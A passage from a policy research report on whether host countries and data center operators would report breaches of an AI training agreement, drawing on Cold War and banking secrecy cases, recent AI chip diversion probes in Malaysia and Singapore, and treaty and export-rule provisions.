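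The other hosts soon followed. Czechoslovakia, which had also just replaced its communist government, first confirmed that it had 72 missiles that might be SS-23s, but within about a week an official there spoke of "less than 10". The Roanoke Times (1990) reported on March 28 that Moscow had named the three recipients after questions from Washington. In September, the Republican congressman Henry Hyde (1990) complained in *The SS-23 Issue* that the United States still had to take the East Europeans' word for the number of missiles. He thought Washington would have remained "totally in the dark" if their governments had not become more open.

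Gunold dates the East German announcement to January 31, five weeks before the press reports, but the March date seems more likely. He also says that the announcement greatly surprised Western intelligence services, yet the US government was still assuring Congress three weeks after January 31 that the missiles were gone. If Gunold's date were right, the announcement would have come before the newspaper report, and East Germany would be the only host in these cases to come forward without any public pressure.

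Whether the Soviet Union broke the treaty depends mainly on when it transferred the missiles. The treaty covered only missiles that belonged to the United States or the Soviet Union. Moscow said it had given the SS-23s away before signing, and a later Arms Control Association article dates the transfers to 1985. US sources told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that a transfer after the agreement would have been a violation, but Hyde doubted that anyone could still verify the date.

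The United States accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith. During the talks, the Soviet Union had insisted that West Germany give up its Pershing 1A missiles. The United States argued that a treaty between the superpowers could not cover them, but West Germany eventually promised to destroy them. All that time, Soviet allies had SS-23 missiles in the same legal position. Ronald Lehman, the director of the US arms control agency, told senators he couldn't call the SS-23s illegal, "but we didn't know they were there, so they were covert".

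The three hosts had not signed the treaty, so it gave them no penalty for keeping the missiles and no reward for giving them up. Germany and the Czech Republic destroyed theirs. In 1997, Bulgaria and Slovakia rejected an American request to do the same, citing costs, environmental problems and national security, and Bulgaria did not finish destroying its missiles until October 2002, according to BTA's *Bulgaria Completes Demolition of SS-23, Scud, FROG Missile Systems*. An AI agreement that bound only the United States and China could leave a similar gap if a host country owned the chips itself.

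### American nuclear weapons in Greenland

Denmark's public policy was to allow no nuclear weapons on its territory, including Greenland. In 1957 the United States wanted to be able to store some at Thule, its air base in northwest Greenland. It believed a 1951 defense agreement already gave it that right, but on November 13 the American ambassador still asked the Danish prime minister, H. C. Hansen, whether his government wished to be told before any were stored there.

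Hansen answered five days later with a note that he described as "informal, personal, highly secret" and limited to one copy for each side, according to the US State Department's *Informal Record of Remarks*. The note said that the ambassador's remarks did not "give rise to any comments from my side", in the translation in fred.dk's *No nuclear arms on Danish soil*. The Americans took this as permission. In December, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thanked Hansen for the "helpful arrangements", according to the Nautilus Institute's *Denmark FOIA Documents*. The first weapons reached Thule in February 1958, and there were some at the base until 1965.

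The US military ran the base, so all Hansen had to do was not object. American commanders and the crews who handled the weapons knew about them. Few people on the Danish side seem to have known about the note. *Den størst mulige fleksibilitet. Dansk atomvåbenpolitik 1956-1960*, a study of Danish nuclear policy in those years, argues that the people in charge of national security deceived the rest of the government. American officials had considered not asking Denmark, since it might "rather not know officially".

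An accident nearly exposed the secret in January 1968, when an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule. Within hours the Danish foreign minister declared that there were no nuclear weapons in Greenland, and the prime minister said that no aircraft carrying them could fly over it, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. It isn't clear whether either man knew about Hansen's note.

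The story began to come out a quarter of a century later, in 1993, when declassified US Air Force records showed that American bombers had carried nuclear weapons over Greenland (Kristensen, *Secrecy On A Sliding Scale*). Former Thule workers, who feared that contamination from the crash had made them ill, were also pressing the Danish government for answers. The government admitted the flights but at first insisted that there had never been nuclear weapons on the ground.

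An internal review then found documents about the 1957 exchange. According to the Nuclear Information Project's *Denmark's Thulegate*, the government gave parliament a four-page report in June 1995 that blamed Hansen, who had died in 1960. A month later the United States confirmed that it had kept weapons at Thule. The secret had lasted more than 37 years and came out about 30 years after the last weapons left. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published another collection of documents about Greenland in June 2025, according to the Sri Lanka Guardian (2025).

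Thule shows how little a host government may have to do. If a data center already has its permits, a government that suspects what a tenant is training could help by not asking about it. One official could make that decision, and his successors might never learn of it.

### CIA prisons in Poland, Romania and Lithuania

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons abroad, known as black sites, including one at Stare Kiejkuty in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights found beyond reasonable doubt that two prisoners, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri and Abu Zubaydah, arrived in Poland on a CIA aircraft on December 5, 2002, and that they were tortured there, according to the European Implementation Network's *CIA programme of extraordinary rendition and secret detention* (2017). Al-Nashiri left on June 6, 2003, according to the court's *Al Nashiri v. Poland*.

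The CIA ran the prison, but it needed Poland to provide a site, let the planes land and keep outsiders away. Senior politicians and intelligence officers knew at least that the CIA was using the base, and airport staff and border guards saw parts of the operation. In 2014 the Washington Post reported, citing former CIA officials, that the agency had given Polish intelligence $15 million in cash.

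The same newspaper had revealed the prisons on November 2, 2005, using information from American and foreign officials. It withheld the names of the Eastern European countries at the US government's request. Human Rights Watch named Poland and Romania a few days later. By then the Polish prison had been closed for about two years. The one in Romania had opened in September 2003 and closed three days after the article appeared. A third, in Lithuania, operated from February 2005 until March 2006, more than four months after the story broke. The public did not learn about it until ABC News named Lithuania in 2009.

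Press exposure did not make the hosts admit anything. President George W. Bush acknowledged the program in September 2006 without saying where the prisons had been. Cerna, a retired lawyer from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, notes that the American and Polish governments repeatedly denied that the sites existed. The Open Society Justice Initiative, which brought al-Nashiri's case in May 2011, says Poland was still refusing to confirm its site when the court ruled.

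In July 2014 the European Court of Human Rights held Poland responsible for allowing the secret detention and torture on its soil. The court's *Judgments Al Nashiri and Abu Zubaydah v Poland* (2014) also found that Poland had failed to give it the information it needed. Poland challenged the ruling and lost in February 2015 (Common Dreams, 2015). The court ruled against Romania and Lithuania in May 2018, more than 12 years after the prisons there had closed.

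### American money in Swiss banks

In the Swiss case, the outside government, the United States, was deceived. Americans owe US tax on income from anywhere in the world and have to report their foreign accounts. Since the 1930s, Swiss law had made it a crime for bankers to reveal their clients' business. An American who wanted to hide money needed a willing bank, and the bank needed the Swiss government only to keep enforcing its secrecy law. The bank corresponds to a data center's operator, the client to the developer, and the United States to a home government that doesn't know about the breach.

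Many people knew parts of this secret, including the clients, their bankers and the bankers' managers. Bradley Birkenfeld, an American who had worked for the Swiss bank UBS in Geneva and had complained internally about its practices, was the first to give US authorities a detailed inside account. He went to them in 2007. American prosecutors later dated the UBS scheme from 2000, so it had run for about seven years by then.

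Prosecutors said he had hidden his own dealings with one wealthy client, and he pleaded guilty in 2008 and went to prison. In 2012, soon after his release, the US tax authority paid him a $104 million reward for reporting. His case could discourage or encourage a potential informer, but the reward came five years after he first talked, so he couldn't have counted on it.

Switzerland helped the United States pursue its banks' customers only when secrecy had become more dangerous to the banks than disclosure. In February 2009, UBS admitted helping American clients evade taxes and paid $780 million to avoid prosecution. The Swiss financial regulator feared that an American indictment could ruin the bank, so it ordered UBS to hand over the names of about 250 clients. In August, Switzerland agreed to give the United States details of about 4,450 accounts. A Swiss court blocked this deal in January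 2010, and it went ahead only after the Swiss parliament approved it that June.

On August 29, 2013, the US and Swiss governments signed a joint statement about the US Department of Justice's *Program for Non-Prosecution Agreements or Non-Target Letters for Swiss Banks* (2013). The program gave banks that thought they might have committed tax offenses until the end of the year to come forward. It excluded banks already under investigation, including UBS and Credit Suisse, according to the American law firm Fox Rothschild (2017). Penalties were higher for accounts opened after the UBS case became public.

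A bank that took the offer had to tell the Americans which other banks had sent money to its secret accounts or received money when it closed them, according to the US Department of Justice. A bank that stayed silent therefore risked being named by its competitors. Between March 2015 and January 2016, 80 banks signed agreements and paid more than $1.36 billion, an average of about $17 million each, according to the department. They confessed to avoid "potentially ruinous" US court cases, according to Swissinfo.

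The program resembles a leniency program that rewards every informer. Spagnolo's theory suggests that this should weaken the race to report first, but the program still worked, probably because the threat of punishment was so believable. The Americans had already made UBS pay, and Wegelin, Switzerland's oldest private bank, had pleaded guilty in January 2013 and announced that it would close. Most of the confessions came after the risk of punishment had risen, as in Motta and Polo's model.

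### Whether hosts reported

The table compares the four cases. Each duration runs from the start of the arrangement (for the missiles, from the 1985 transfers) until the public, or in the Swiss case the US authorities, learned the secret.

| Case | What the host government had to do | How long silence held | Who broke it | Still running at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-23 missiles | Keep them in its army and say nothing | About 5 years | The East German press and a new government | Yes, though East Germany had started destroying its missiles |
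| Nuclear weapons at Thule | Not object | 37 years | Declassified US records, former base workers and a Danish review | No |
| CIA prisons | Provide a site and keep outsiders away | 3 years in Poland, 2 in Romania, over 4 in Lithuania | Officials who spoke to reporters, and human rights investigators | Only in Romania |
| Accounts at UBS | Enforce its bank secrecy law | About 7 years | A former employee | Yes |

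These cases give little support to the hypothesis that hosts report the other parties while the arrangement is still running. Unless Gunold's date is right, none of the eight host governments volunteered its secret. East Germany came closest, but the government that admitted to the missiles was not the one that had accepted them. Switzerland gave up names under threat. According to a later US Senate investigation, Romania demanded that the CIA close the prison once the story was out, which ended the arrangement but did not expose it.

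However, these cases are not a fair test of what hosts would do under an AI agreement. Hansen had no inspecting body to go to, and nobody would have rewarded Poland for exposing the CIA. Reporting would have damaged these governments' relations with a powerful ally, so the value of reporting first, in the condition for silence, was close to zero or negative for them. Only the Swiss banks received an offer of leniency, and 80 of them took it. This suggests operators respond to leniency when the threat behind it is serious, but it is much weaker evidence about governments.

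The role of the home government also differed. The Soviet Union ran the secret arrangements in Eastern Europe, and the United States ran those in Greenland and at the CIA prisons, so the government best able to punish the host was the one asking it to keep quiet. In the Swiss case, the United States wanted the truth and could threaten the banks with criminal charges. A breach at Stargate UAE would be closer to the Swiss case if OpenAI hid it from Washington, and more like Thule in Greenland or the CIA prison at Stare Kiejkuty if Washington had approved it.

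The shortest-lived secret in the table lasted two years. A forbidden training run could last hours or weeks, so if a breach stayed secret for two years, the developer would have finished the model and probably several successors. Exposure that late would not stop the run, but the prospect of it might still deter a developer that expected to be punished.

### What broke the silence

A second hypothesis is that disclosure comes from changes of government, individual insiders or outside investigators. All four cases fit, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because those categories cover almost every way a secret can come out other than a report by the host or discovery by official monitoring. The failure of official monitoring is more informative. US inspectors carried out more than 400 inspections under the INF Treaty without finding any of the SS-23s held by Soviet allies, because they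 had the right to inspect only Soviet missile sites.

A change of government helped expose the missiles, but it isn't enough by itself. It probably helped in East Berlin and Prague because the old rulers' relationship with Moscow was collapsing too, so the new ones had less reason to protect it. Poland's governing party lost power in the autumn of 2005, just before the Washington Post story, but its successors also valued the alliance with the United States and kept up the denials. Denmark changed governments many times between 1957 and 1995, though the later ones may not have known there was anything to reveal.

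For this reason, an election in Malaysia, for example, probably wouldn't lead to reports about a data center in Johor unless it also changed the country's relations with the foreign power behind the breach. The Gulf monarchies don't change rulers through elections. A political change in the country behind the breach could matter more. The first evidence about Thule came from American archives, and a new administration in Washington might similarly release records of a breach that an earlier one had approved.

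Insiders helped expose these secrets in different ways. Birkenfeld brought evidence from inside the operator, and the Post's sources included officials of the government that ran the prisons. The Thule workers probably knew nothing about Hansen's note, but their questions about their health helped force the Danish government to search its files. A data center technician could have a similar effect by complaining about unpaid overtime during an undeclared run.

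Outside investigators usually built on what insiders or documents had already revealed. The European Court of Human Rights established the facts about the prisons in far more detail than the first newspaper reports, but it ruled 9 to 13 years after those reports. Such rulings would help an AI agreement mainly by making hosts expect that denial won't work forever.

### The secrets nobody exposed

All of this evidence comes from arrangements that were eventually exposed. Any that remain secret are missing from the table, just as undetected cartels are missing from cartel statistics, so such arrangements probably stay secret for longer than these cases suggest.

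Cases in which hosts reported or prevented a breach could be missing from the record too. A government might privately warn a rival power, and both might prefer to end the arrangement without telling anyone. Or it might refuse to host something illegal, leaving no breach to expose. If such cases are common, hosts are better safeguards than they appear. The other missing cases would make hosts worse safeguards than they appear, and nobody knows which kind is more common.

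The number of cases is also small. If hosts reported 30% of all such arrangements, and the eight here were independent and randomly chosen, there would be about a 6% chance that none of them had been reported. They are not really independent, because three hosts kept the Soviet Union's secret and four kept America's. If we count them as four cases, the chance of seeing no reports would be about 6% even if hosts reported half the time. So the record makes it hard to believe that hosts nearly always report, but it doesn't rule out that a substantial minority would.

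A version of this comparison made in 1992 would have left out Thule, which stayed secret longer than any other case in the table. Hansen had written his note 35 years earlier, but it was still secret, and Denmark was still known as a country that had never allowed nuclear weapons on its soil.

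## Disputed uses of foreign AI data centers since 2024

Recent disputes over American AI chips in Southeast Asia are the closest parallel so far to a treaty breach at a foreign-hosted data center. They involve the same kinds of parties, but they concern US export controls rather than a treaty. Malaysia and Singapore do not enforce those controls, which mostly restricted where the chips could be sent. Until a new US rule in November 2026, a Chinese company could usually lawfully rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import. An operator that did not disclose a Chinese tenant therefore often had no violation to report.

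### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore, began as part of 7Road, according to the Indian Express journalist Chakraborty. 7Road is a Chinese gaming and cloud company that US lawmakers have linked to the Chinese government. Megaspeed had no revenue in 2023 but more than $294 million in 2024, when its assets grew about 90-fold to almost $3 billion.

Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, bought at least $4.8 billion worth of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records that the New York Times cited. Megaspeed's data centers are in Malaysia and Indonesia, and it reportedly rents chips at several sites to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and AI company. Speedmatrix is itself a tenant in Malaysia, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. This is the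 usual arrangement in Johor.

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after what it later called "proactive monitoring" for chip diversion, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Late that year, US investigators reportedly found unopened boxes of new Nvidia chips at a Speedmatrix facility, which made them suspect that the chips were going to China, though the company could also have been waiting to install them. Megaspeed then paused its direct orders, but Speedmatrix kept buying.

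In February 2025, Singapore started its own investigation into several companies, including Megaspeed, that it suspected of making false declarations about servers they had sent through Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on June 24, 2025, when US officials came to check on the company's chips, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). The two governments had been investigating the same company for about four months without Singapore knowing about the American inquiry.

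In May 2025 the Commerce Department had also asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, but Speedmatrix was still acquiring Nvidia-based equipment eight months later. Speedmatrix may have bought from server makers, or the list may not have covered subsidiaries. The US government did not disclose the "no sell" decision until November 2026.

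Megaspeed denied wrongdoing after press reports in late 2025 described the purchases. It said US officials, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites and found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. The Malaysian ministry later said it had "never cleared" the company and that any visits were routine.

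At least one landlord replaced Megaspeed with another cloud company. In February 2026, Bridge Data Centres told its lenders that it had reassigned 68.4 MW earmarked for Megaspeed at a Malaysian site, enough to power roughly 50,000 H100s. If Bridge acted because of the allegations, it protected itself without publicly accusing anyone.

In late October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials were examining ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed chief executive who is not related to him. The officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23. The board said senior US officials had given it confidence that his return posed no national security risk, according to Mint's *‘We will continue to grow’*. The board is still investigating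 whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him.

Also on November 23, the United States filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to its trade blacklist.

### What is established about Megaspeed

No authority has publicly found that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The US blacklisted the companies over a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. That standard is much lower than proof of diversion. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has said there is no evidence that the hardware left his country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

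Singapore found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had made false declarations about servers, but police concluded that she had given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. Singapore barred her from returning and is still investigating the company and six other people.

The claims about Chinese control rest on press reports. CNBC reported that Alibaba had secretly provided much of Speedmatrix's funding through shell companies. Such funding could matter legally even if every chip is still in Malaysia, because renting chips to Chinese customers may have been lawful only if the operator was not acting for a Chinese company. According to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, Alibaba says that the United States blacklisted its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, by mistake and that the subsidiary never diverted restricted chips.

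Nvidia has said its checks found no Chinese shareholders in Megaspeed and no evidence of diversion. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Beijing calls the spying allegations groundless, and US Attorney General Todd Blanche has said investigators have not decided whether Alice Huang was a spy.

Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips. A credible count that found all of them would weaken the smuggling allegation, but it wouldn't settle who controls the company.

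### Servers resold in Singapore

Singapore's wider investigation has led to criminal charges against other companies. The investigation began with an anonymous tip that did not come from any government, according to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). Police raided the suspects on February 26, 2025, and prosecutors charged three men the next day. Public statements don't show whether the tip mentioned Megaspeed.

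The main charges concern the Aperia Group, three related Singapore companies. Between November 2023 and February 2025, their officers allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that one of the companies would be the end user of the servers it was buying (Singapore Police Force, *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges*, 2026). Prosecutors in a related case say that Aperia International, one of the three, sold 917 servers to two other firms. By November 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies in all.

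Singapore could bring these cases under its own fraud law, without enforcing American export law. Lying to a supplier to obtain servers can be fraud in Singapore, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Similarly, a host country with no law against large training runs could prosecute an operator for fraud if it lied about what its chips were for.

Police froze a house worth about 55 million Singapore dollars that one company officer had allegedly bought partly with 38 million from the crimes. If so, a reward of a few million would not have tempted him to report his partners, but it might have worked on an employee who knew about the false statements and got none of the profit.

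Singapore also had trouble getting evidence from abroad. Its home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the government could not see what happened to the servers after they reached Malaysia, so it had asked both Malaysia and the United States for information. The Straits Times reports that Super Micro, an American company, gave investigators only "limited cooperation". Singapore asked the US Justice Department and the FBI several times for help with the company but says it received little. A host that investigates a breach in good faith could have the same problem, since the chip supplier's records may be in another country.

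### Oracle, Tencent and ByteDance

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Oracle had agreed to lease about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia to Tencent, the Chinese technology company, for five years. The contract was worth about $7 billion, with 30% due upfront. US rules at the time allowed such leases, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is ORCL Stock Jumping Over 2.5% In Overnight Trading?*

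Weeks later the same newspaper reported that Oracle had canceled the contract after US officials raised concerns. Officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had urged Tencent to support Chinese chips. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company responded to its questions, according to Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026).

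If the report is accurate, the US government stopped a lawful deal just by objecting to it. Oracle could afford to give up the lease, which would have brought in about $1.4 billion a year, less than 2% of its annualized revenue based on the latest quarter.

ByteDance is the closest example of the hosted training that an AI agreement would regulate. Oracle is one of its major suppliers in Asia and has several data centers in Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is ORCL Stock Sliding Overnight?* In a November letter, Senator Maria Cantwell cited press reports that ByteDance and Alibaba had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, and complained that the Commerce Department had not blocked this practice. Renting chips this way was generally lawful, so ByteDance's presence in Malaysia shows how easily a developer can use foreign sites but is little evidence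 of whether anyone would report a breach.

### Who supplied the information

| Case | First known source | Who came forward without outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Servers resold in Singapore | Anonymous tip | No company is known to have; Singapore acted on the tip without a foreign request |
| Megaspeed | US government monitoring, followed by trade records in the press | No company is known to have; Singapore investigated before it knew of US interest |
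| Oracle and Tencent | Journalists' unnamed sources | Nobody known |
| ByteDance | Journalists | Nobody known, but there may have been nothing to report |

No operator in these cases is known to have reported its own conduct or a customer's before outsiders asked questions. An employee, a competitor or an unpaid supplier could have sent the anonymous tip. The American phrase "proactive monitoring" is equally vague and may conceal a tip from a company or an intelligence source.

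Singapore comes closest to a host that acted on its own, since no government had asked it to investigate. But the servers only passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, so it could investigate without threatening data centers on its own territory. It also had a reputation as a business hub to protect, and it knew that the US was paying attention. A journalist at the March 2025 press conference said that members of the US House of Representatives had already named Singapore as a possible route for banned chips.

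Nvidia knew a great deal about who was buying its chips, but according to the US account, it cut off Megaspeed only after investigators asked for sales records. The company may have acted earlier in private. In December 2024 it reportedly asked Super Micro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to Bangkok Post's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*.

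Much of the evidence in the Megaspeed case concerns physical goods, such as shipments and unopened boxes. Similar evidence could expose an undeclared data center or missing chips, but it would not reveal a forbidden training run at a declared site, where the chips arrive legally and stay there.

### Why Malaysia acted when it did

Malaysia, which hosts the servers, mostly acted after others had raised concerns. On March 3, 2025, the day Singapore's minister spoke publicly about the servers, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was investigating them too, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Nvidia AI chip fraud case under probe*. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to send advanced US AI chips out of the country, though it still doesn't require permits to import them.

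Malaysia's position on Speedmatrix changed within days. On November 10, 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysia had not opened an investigation because nobody had given his ministry evidence of a crime. On November 12 he said that if the company had bought the chips for its own data centers, "I cannot see what law that we need to use", according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The next day his ministry announced that it was checking with customs whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips. By then Jensen Huang had resigned, and Singapore had announced that it was investigating whether the servers had left Malaysia.

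A Malaysian official who knew that Alibaba was renting chips from Megaspeed had no breach of Malaysian law to report, which explains part of this delay. It doesn't explain why the government waited to check for re-exports, which have required a permit since July 2025.

Limited information is another plausible reason. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that in late November the trade ministry still had no details from operators about their customers based in China. Johari's statements suggest that officials suspected more than they could prove. On November 12 he said that some tenants had imported chips and later re-exported them. Six days later he said that Malaysia had not received evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in violation of US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.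 He said he would need names and shipping documents before accusing anyone.

Malaysia also had a commercial reason not to scrutinize how its data centers were used. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of its approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). But the same interest gave it a reason not to defy the United States, which was the largest foreign investor at about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion from China. Malaysian builders also depend heavily on Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026).

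US pressure best explains the timing. The 2025 permit rule followed pressure from Washington, and a Malaysian investment bank hoped it would "placate the US", according to The Sun Malaysia's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres*. After the November blacklisting, the ministry arranged for data center operators to be told not to host or serve the seven companies. Malaysia may have tolerated Chinese tenants while they were profitable and lawful, then acted once they endangered its larger business with the United States. A host that behaved this way under an AI agreement would help inspectors mainly when a powerful government was already watching.

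### Malaysia's plan to count chips

On November 12 Johari announced that Malaysia would legally require data centers to disclose how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. The government also wants to know who operates each site and which large cloud companies are behind it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The government has approved 117 projects, of which 55 are running. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a data center bill to parliament in 2027.

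Comparing a tenant's chip imports with its electricity use could reveal missing chips. A tenant that had imported 7,500 H100s would need roughly 10 MW to run them all. If its hall drew only 2 MW for months, most of the chips would be idle, still in their boxes, or gone. A power reading can't show which, and officials can't work out the number of chips from electricity use alone because equipment varies too much between data centers. Inspectors would need to check serial numbers on site, and Johari has not said whether the law will provide for that.

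Malaysia also plans to charge data centers for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use. That would make it more expensive to keep a half-empty data hall to hide the fact that chips had been moved abroad.

The plan has two gaps that would matter under an AI agreement. Landlords may know which cloud company rents a hall but not who its customers are, and confidentiality agreements restrict what many operators can disclose. The chip count will also cover only hardware subject to US export controls, so a developer could train a model above an agreed limit on exempt chips that the site would not have to declare.

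## Treaty clauses and export rules that bind hosts and operators

Malaysia's planned law would make operators disclose more to their own government. An international agreement would also have to settle which country declares a hosted site to the others, who must admit inspectors, who is responsible for a breach, and what happens to a party that reports one. Arms control treaties have workable answers to the first two questions. Both the treaties and the American chip rules contain very little about what happens to a party that reports a breach.

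### Arms control treaties with host countries

| Treaty | Who declares | Who admits inspectors | What a violator risks | What a host gains by reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (1987) | The United States and the Soviet Union | Both of them, and the countries that hosted their missiles | The other side's withdrawal | Nothing |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) | The country that owns the equipment | The host, though the owner answers for its own bases | Other members' withdrawal | Nothing |
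| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | The owner, and also the host | Owner and host | Loss of membership rights, or referral to the United Nations | A paid cleanup, but only for weapons left without its consent |

The INF Treaty opened missile bases in other countries to inspection, so the United States and the Soviet Union needed the host countries' consent. On December 11, 1987, three days after the two powers signed the treaty, Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed with the United States to let Soviet inspectors onto the American bases on their soil. East Germany and Czechoslovakia made a similar agreement with the Soviet Union, while their own armies kept the undeclared SS-23s.

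These hosts had to let inspectors in but had few other duties. They made no declarations and had no seat on the commission where the superpowers discussed complaints. A Dutch official who suspected the Americans of hiding a missile would have had no formal way to report it.

An AI agreement between the United States and China could easily copy the side agreement, with the UAE promising to admit Chinese inspectors to Stargate UAE. But once INF inspectors had named a site, the inspected side had up to nine hours to bring them there, and a run of 10^24 FLOP on 35,000 GB300s would take only eight. Inspectors would rarely arrive in time to see such a run, so they would need records that the operator couldn't erase.

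The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, and its rules covered sites that held foreign equipment. If a base in Germany held only American tanks, the United States took on the duties of the inspected country there. If several countries kept equipment at one site, each answered for its own. (Russia left the treaty in 2023, and NATO's members then suspended it.) At a data center, the same rule would make the owner of the chips answerable. Public sources don't establish who owns the chips at Stargate UAE, so an agreement would first have to require disclosure of who owns the chips at every site.

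The Chemical Weapons Convention places the heaviest duties on hosts. A member has to report chemical weapons on its territory even if another country owns them and controls the place where they are. It also has to outlaw forbidden activity by any person or company on its territory, and by its own citizens, but not its companies, abroad. If an AI treaty used the same wording, the UAE would have to outlaw a forbidden run by OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, while the United States would only have to make it a crime for the American employees who took part.

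Any member of the convention can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place where it suspects a violation. The visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers one benefit to a host that comes forward. A country that left chemical weapons on another's territory without consent must pay to destroy them. China declared Japanese weapons left there during the Second World War, and Japan has been paying to dig them up. But a host that had agreed to store the weapons would get nothing, and a host in an AI training breach would often have agreed to the training.

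Digital embassies, a newer kind of hosting, could make inspection harder than under any of these treaties. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of government databases in a Luxembourg data center that Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian approval, EnterpriseAM reports. No Gulf state has a digital embassy yet, but the consultant Jesse Marks thinks some have probably discussed one. A host that had signed away its right of entry could promise inspectors access only if the country that owned the data had consented in advance.

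### When a host's help is itself a violation

A host can be responsible under general international law even if a treaty has no clause about hosts. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, published articles on state responsibility in 2001. Article 16 makes a state responsible for helping another state commit a wrong if the helper knew the circumstances and the act would also have been wrong for the helper to commit. The International Court of Justice treated Article 16 as binding custom in 2007, although the articles are not a treaty.

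Each condition leaves a gap for a data center. A host that never joined the AI agreement has no duty to limit training, so the second condition fails. The three countries that kept SS-23s for Moscow would have escaped responsibility for the same reason. Article 16 also requires a wrongful act by another state, and if OpenAI hid a training run from Washington, that would not automatically count as an act of the United States.

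Silence may not count as help either. In the same 2007 case, the court distinguished complicity, which requires a positive act, from a failure to prevent a wrong. A host that kept supplying electricity after it learned of a state-backed run would be more exposed to a claim of complicity than one that learned of the run a week afterward and said nothing. So Article 16 gives a host a reason to cut the power, but hardly any reason to report. To get reports, an agreement would have to make silence itself a violation.

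### What the MIRI draft offers an informer

Scher and colleagues would have the coalition find undeclared chips through methods such as mandatory reporting, supply-chain tracking, intelligence work, monitoring of power use, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. They also list whistleblowers and interviews as ways to check the ban on dangerous AI research. Whistleblowers are individuals, and neither passage includes a lighter penalty for a company or government that comes forward.

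Most of the pressure in the proposal is on countries. The coalition would use export controls on chips and chipmaking supplies, economic sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt dangerous AI projects if necessary. It would also offer reluctant countries rewards for joining, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted work. The coalition could offer the same access to a host that reported a breach, though Scher and colleagues propose this access only as a reason to join.

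A non-member could face sanctions for hosting a forbidden run, but it would have no promise of being spared if it reported the run. The simplest remedy would be to let non-members apply for leniency on the same terms as members.

The proposal supports separate verification by the United States and China as well as joint verification, which helps informers because someone who didn't trust Washington to act against an American developer could report to China instead. An Oracle employee who did that today might face prosecution for espionage. An agreement would have to make contact with either side's inspectors lawful, and getting the US Congress to accept this would probably be one of the hardest parts of the negotiation.

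### American approvals for chips in the Gulf

Chip export rules already bind operators, and losing access to new chips is an effective penalty because a site without them soon falls behind. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. According to Just Security, the approval came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", so both companies had to report regularly to Washington. Only a first batch had reached G42 by July 2026, when Washington changed the terms for the UAE.

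The official text of the July rule is in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It lets three groups receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and Core42, a G42 company that sells computing power.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

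The exemption applies only if the recipient and every end user are on the list, so Oracle could import chips without a license for OpenAI's use but not for an unlisted tenant's.

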